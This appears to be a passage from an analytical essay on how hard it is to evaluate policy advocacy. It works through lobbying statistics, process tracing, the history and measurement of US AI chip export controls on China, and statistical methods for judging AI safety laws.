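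On almost seven in ten of the issues, policy had not changed after two years, and on six in ten it still had not changed after four. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. Lobbying on most of the issues went on for at least six years. The advocacy director who gives his bill a 70% chance of passing this year could start from these figures, although a state legislature may act faster than Congress.

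Lobbying spending poorly predicted who would win. On the 64 issues where Baumgartner and colleagues could make the comparison, the side that spent more got what it wanted 52% of the time. Lobbying may still have been effective, because opposing sides tended to have similar resources, so two effective campaigns could cancel out, and the existing policy might itself be the result of earlier lobbying. About 40% of the advocates were government officials, which makes it even harder to tell how much an outside group contributed to a win.

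### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

In a 2011 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt used two American campaigns to explain why advocacy is hard to evaluate. Campaigners for health care reform and for limits on greenhouse gases both spent many years and a lot of money building support. Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mostly luck. They also doubt that tactics transfer from one campaign to the next, because opponents adapt and a tactic can stop working once everyone uses it, as happened with flooding Congress with phone calls.

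Interim goals can also mislead. A modest early law may convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or it may alert the opposition. Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to back many different efforts and judge them as a whole over the longest feasible period. They would evaluate organisations instead of individual campaigns, asking whether each one adapts when politics changes, keeps finding good people and has the respect of others in its field.

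Judging an organisation over many campaigns reduces the role of luck, but slowly. Suppose an ordinary group wins 30% of its two-year campaigns and a better one wins 40%. A funder would need to see about 136 campaigns to tell the two groups apart, by the same formula that gave 153 predictions for the skilled colleague. A group that ran ten campaigns in every Congress would take 27 years to run that many.

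Teles and Schmitt want funders to rely on an experienced evaluator with good contacts rather than a count of wins. They compare her to a foreign intelligence analyst, who forms a judgment from many imperfect sources. But the evaluator's judgment also needs feedback, and she gets it from the same slow and ambiguous outcomes as the advocates. Lobbying groups' reputations may not help her much. Fortune magazine used to survey legislators, their staff and lobbyists to list Washington's 25 most powerful lobbying groups. Baumgartner and colleagues found that having more of these groups on a side did not significantly improve its chances of winning, and that the list mostly reflected resources. An evaluator who knows one policy area well should do better than a magazine survey, but Teles and Schmitt offer no scored record of evaluators' judgments to show this.

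### Tracing one decision

Professional evaluators of advocacy replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that their field offers more than randomised trials. They help clients spell out how they expect change to happen, then check along the way which assumptions were wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, a later article in the same publication, proposes scoring a campaign on nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions, to aid expert judgment.

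Process tracing is a more detailed method for examining a single decision. The evaluator lists the steps by which an advocate's work could have led to the decision, along with rival explanations, then works out what evidence each would have left. Suppose a group claims that its memo persuaded a committee to add an incident-reporting duty to a bill. For that to be true, the committee's staff must have received the memo before they wrote the clause. Evaluators call this a hoop test. A claim that fails it is almost certainly false, but passing does not prove the claim, because staff receive many memos that they never use.

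A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. In this case it might be an email in which a staffer sends the memo to the legislature's lawyers and asks them to draft from it. Suppose the evaluator initially gives the group's claim a 20% chance of being true. She thinks she would find such an email 15% of the time if the memo had mattered and 1% of the time if it hadn't. Finding it would raise her estimate to

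$$\frac{0.2\times0.15}{0.2\times0.15+0.8\times0.01}\approx 79\%$$

Failing to find it would lower her estimate only to 18%, since staff settle many things in conversation.

A practitioner can learn more from this than from knowing only whether they won or lost, because it may show where the plan failed. Perhaps the staff never read the memo, or they liked it but the chair refused. The result still depends on the evaluator's guesses of 15% and 1%, and on interviews with people who may exaggerate their own role. It also explains only one decision, so it can't show how often such memos work.

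### Four years of chip controls

An advocate who could prove that she had brought about a policy would still need to know what the policy did. US controls on exports of AI chips to China are a useful case because they are important, closely watched and four years old. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls' stated aims include restricting China's access to advanced chips and slowing its development of competing capabilities.

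The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules. These are the main changes, with the last two taken from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making such chips |
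| October 2023 | BIS extends the limits to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted for China |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and restricts 140 more Chinese entities |
| January and May 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing rule, and the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it |
| August 2025 | BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20, which it had restricted earlier that year, in return for 15% of the proceeds |
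| January 2026 | BIS starts considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the use of foreign data centres by Chinese companies and requires licences for chips sent to five more countries |

BIS soon got clear feedback on one weakness in its 2022 rule. Nvidia slowed the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS responded with limits based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area.

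Another weakness took longer to fix. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes how Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips rented time on them in places like Malaysia. BIS did not expressly restrict this practice until November 2026. Enforcement can take even longer to show whether companies are obeying the rules. In July 2025, the software company Cadence pleaded guilty over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021, about ten years after the sales began.

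### What else was changing

To measure the effect of the controls, an evaluator would have to compare China's AI industry with what it would have been without them. But other things changed at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the first rule, and demand for AI chips rose around the world.

Companies could also prepare for restrictions. *Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, explains that BIS made three key rules enforceable before public comment had ended, partly to prevent stockpiling. Chinese buyers could still stock up when they saw signs that a rule was coming. Antitrust terms China imposed in 2020 also require Nvidia to let its Chinese customers buy a year's supply. A company with a stockpile might train models normally for a year or two after losing access, so early results would understate the eventual effect.

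Smuggling makes the supply harder to measure. In 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, over suspected diversion to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*.

China was also building up its own chip industry. Its government had announced in 2014 that it wanted a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030, so Huawei's AI chips are not simply a response to the controls. The controls may have increased demand for those chips, but nobody can observe how many Huawei would have sold without the controls.

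Better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. Nvidia had designed those chips to comply with the 2022 export rule, so their use is better evidence about the weakness in that rule than about the stricter limits that followed, although commentators often treat DeepSeek's success as a sign that the export controls failed.

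The later reversals are also difficult to measure. BIS licensed the sale of nearly 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Yet on July 14, the head of BIS told Congress that exports of the H200 had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Counting licences would therefore suggest a much larger change in policy than counting shipments.

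Officials may not apply a rule the way its text describes. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises New York Times reporting that one approved buyer's listed address was an empty building.

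### Whether the controls worked

The best evidence that the controls had some effect is that Chinese companies went to so much trouble to get around them. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese customers, and that Tencent's president warned the rule could slow the next generation of models in the short term. He may have been preparing investors for disappointing results, so Moonshot's cancelled lease is stronger evidence than his warning. A supporter can argue that China would have had much more computing power without the controls, and that weak enforcement explains why the effect wasn't larger. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the long delay in replacing the Biden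 rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

Critics reply that Chinese developers produced competitive models anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article arguing that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. The controls could also have helped Huawei by keeping its strongest competitor out of the market. If so, the United States lost sales and influence while delaying China only briefly or not at all.

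The rental price of a chip would be more informative than another impressive Chinese model, because supporters of the controls can say that the model would have been even better without them. If Chinese companies consistently paid much more than others for an hour on the same chip, the controls would be making computing power scarce. A small difference would suggest that smuggling and other workarounds had filled the gap, or that Chinese chips were good enough to replace Nvidia's.

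An evaluator could test the claim about efficiency separately. If scarcity forces engineers to learn faster, Chinese laboratories should have improved their efficiency faster than American ones after 2022, and the laboratories with the fewest chips should have improved fastest. The November 2026 rule allows another comparison, because some Chinese companies relied heavily on foreign data centres and others did not. The evaluator could compare how long each group takes to release its next models.

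These comparisons need data that are hard to get. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a database that covers only 10% to 20% of China's computing performance. That share has stayed fairly steady, but the controls may have given Chinese owners a reason to hide their systems, especially if they had used smuggled chips. The low number of H200 shipments is also hard to interpret. Chinese companies might not need the chips, meeting the licence conditions might take a long time, or Beijing might be discouraging purchases, as it did in 2025 when it raised security concerns about the H20.

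Even if the evaluator could establish that the controls had delayed Chinese AI by a year, she would still have to ask whether the delay made people safer. It might limit China's military use of AI, or it might intensify an arms race, as the critic of the Washington think tank's research suspected. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Anyone could then download that model, so a smaller supply of chips in China would not necessarily reduce misuse elsewhere.

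### What better comparisons could add

Evaluators often compare places that adopted a policy with places that didn't. They can't do this for the chip export controls on China, because there is no comparable country that the controls don't cover. State laws on AI safety are hard to compare for a different reason. A developer may follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which would give people in other states the same protection. Evaluators comparing the states would then wrongly conclude that the law had done nothing.

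With an interrupted time series, the evaluator compares a place with its own past. She measures an outcome at regular intervals, works out the trend before the policy, and checks whether the later results depart from it. A simple version is

$$Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t-T)D_t + e_t$$

Here Y might be the number of AI chips reaching China in month t, and T is the month when the rule took effect. D is 0 before that month and 1 afterwards. The constant a and the slope b describe the trend before the rule, c measures any sudden jump, d measures any change in the trend, and e is noise.

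A before-and-after comparison works best when an evaluator has many measurements on each side of the change and little else happens at the same time. The chip rules or their enforcement changed at least five times between December 2024 and January 2026, so with quarterly data she would have about one measurement for each version of the policy. She might also not know which starting date to use, because BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited renting these chips to Chinese companies. That position surprised lawyers who had thought renting them was legal, and Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable.

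A synthetic control is a weighted average of places without a policy, used as a comparison for a place that has it. The evaluator chooses the weights so that the average closely matches the place with the policy in the years before it began, then measures how far the two diverge afterwards. Economists have used this method to estimate how California's 1988 tobacco tax affected smoking, drawing the comparison from a pool of 38 other states.

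To check whether a divergence could be due to chance, the evaluator pretends in turn that each comparison place had adopted the policy. If California's divergence is the largest of all 39, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/39, or 2.6%. With five comparison countries, the probability can't be lower than 1/6, or 17%, however large the policy's effect. She would need at least 19 to reach the usual 5% standard, but few countries have an AI industry like China's, and the controls affected some of the others too. Malaysia and Singapore became major importers of AI chips partly because Chinese companies wanted to rent them there.

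### When no disaster happens

Suppose a government passes a law to prevent a rare kind of AI disaster, and three years go by without one. If disasters happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3λ). The highest rate compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes that chance 5%:

$$e^{-3\lambda}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{3}\approx\frac{3.0}{3}=1.0$$

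The three quiet years are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about one disaster a year. Lowering that limit to one disaster every ten years would take 30 quiet years.

The record is even weaker evidence of whether the law helped. Suppose that without the law there would be one disaster every 20 years on average, and that the law halves the rate. Three quiet years are then only slightly more likely with the law (93%) than without it (86%). To detect the improvement with the same error rates as before (a 5% test with 80% power), an evaluator would need about 400 years of records, even if she knew the original rate exactly.

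She could combine 20 years of records from 20 countries to get 400 years of experience. Those records would contain much less information than 400 independent years, because the countries would probably be using models from the same few companies, and one faulty model could cause trouble in all of them.

### Results that arrive sooner

Practitioners usually have to rely on intermediate results, and evidence of compliance tends to come first. The cancelled lease in Indonesia and the paused chip shipments became public within days of the November 2026 rule. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also describes monthly reports that will cover otherwise exempt shipments to US-headquartered companies in the five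 newly restricted countries.

Officials could look for evasion much as in the A800 case. The rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to at least 570 chips in the H200's class. If many data centres report amounts just below the limit, that would suggest operators are reorganising their business to avoid the rule. Outside researchers might not see these reports, because export licensing records are normally confidential. The figure of 879,000 chips became public only because the chair of a congressional committee used his legal authority to release it.

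Audits may also produce findings early, but they can measure the wrong thing. For licensed H200 exports, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country. The laboratory can't tell who will be using the chips a year later, so a clean test result is weak evidence about their use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on someone being able to verify the final user, detect diversion through other countries and prevent equivalent access through the cloud, but don't provide any of these abilities. BIS has also had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China. Audits of AI developers' safety practices will take longer, since Illinois's requirement doesn't begin until 2028.

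A rise in the incident reports that California's law already requires from developers could mean that more has gone wrong or that companies have become more honest. To investigate, an evaluator could collect incidents that outsiders discovered independently and check what share of them the companies had reported. Suppose companies report 60 incidents in one year and 90 in the next. If they had reported half of the independently discovered incidents in the first year and three-quarters in the second, the estimated total would be 120 in both years (60/0.5 and 90/0.75), which would mean that reporting had improved while the number of incidents stayed the same. This method works only if outsiders are as likely to discover unreported incidents as reported ones, and companies probably try harder to hide the ones they don't report.
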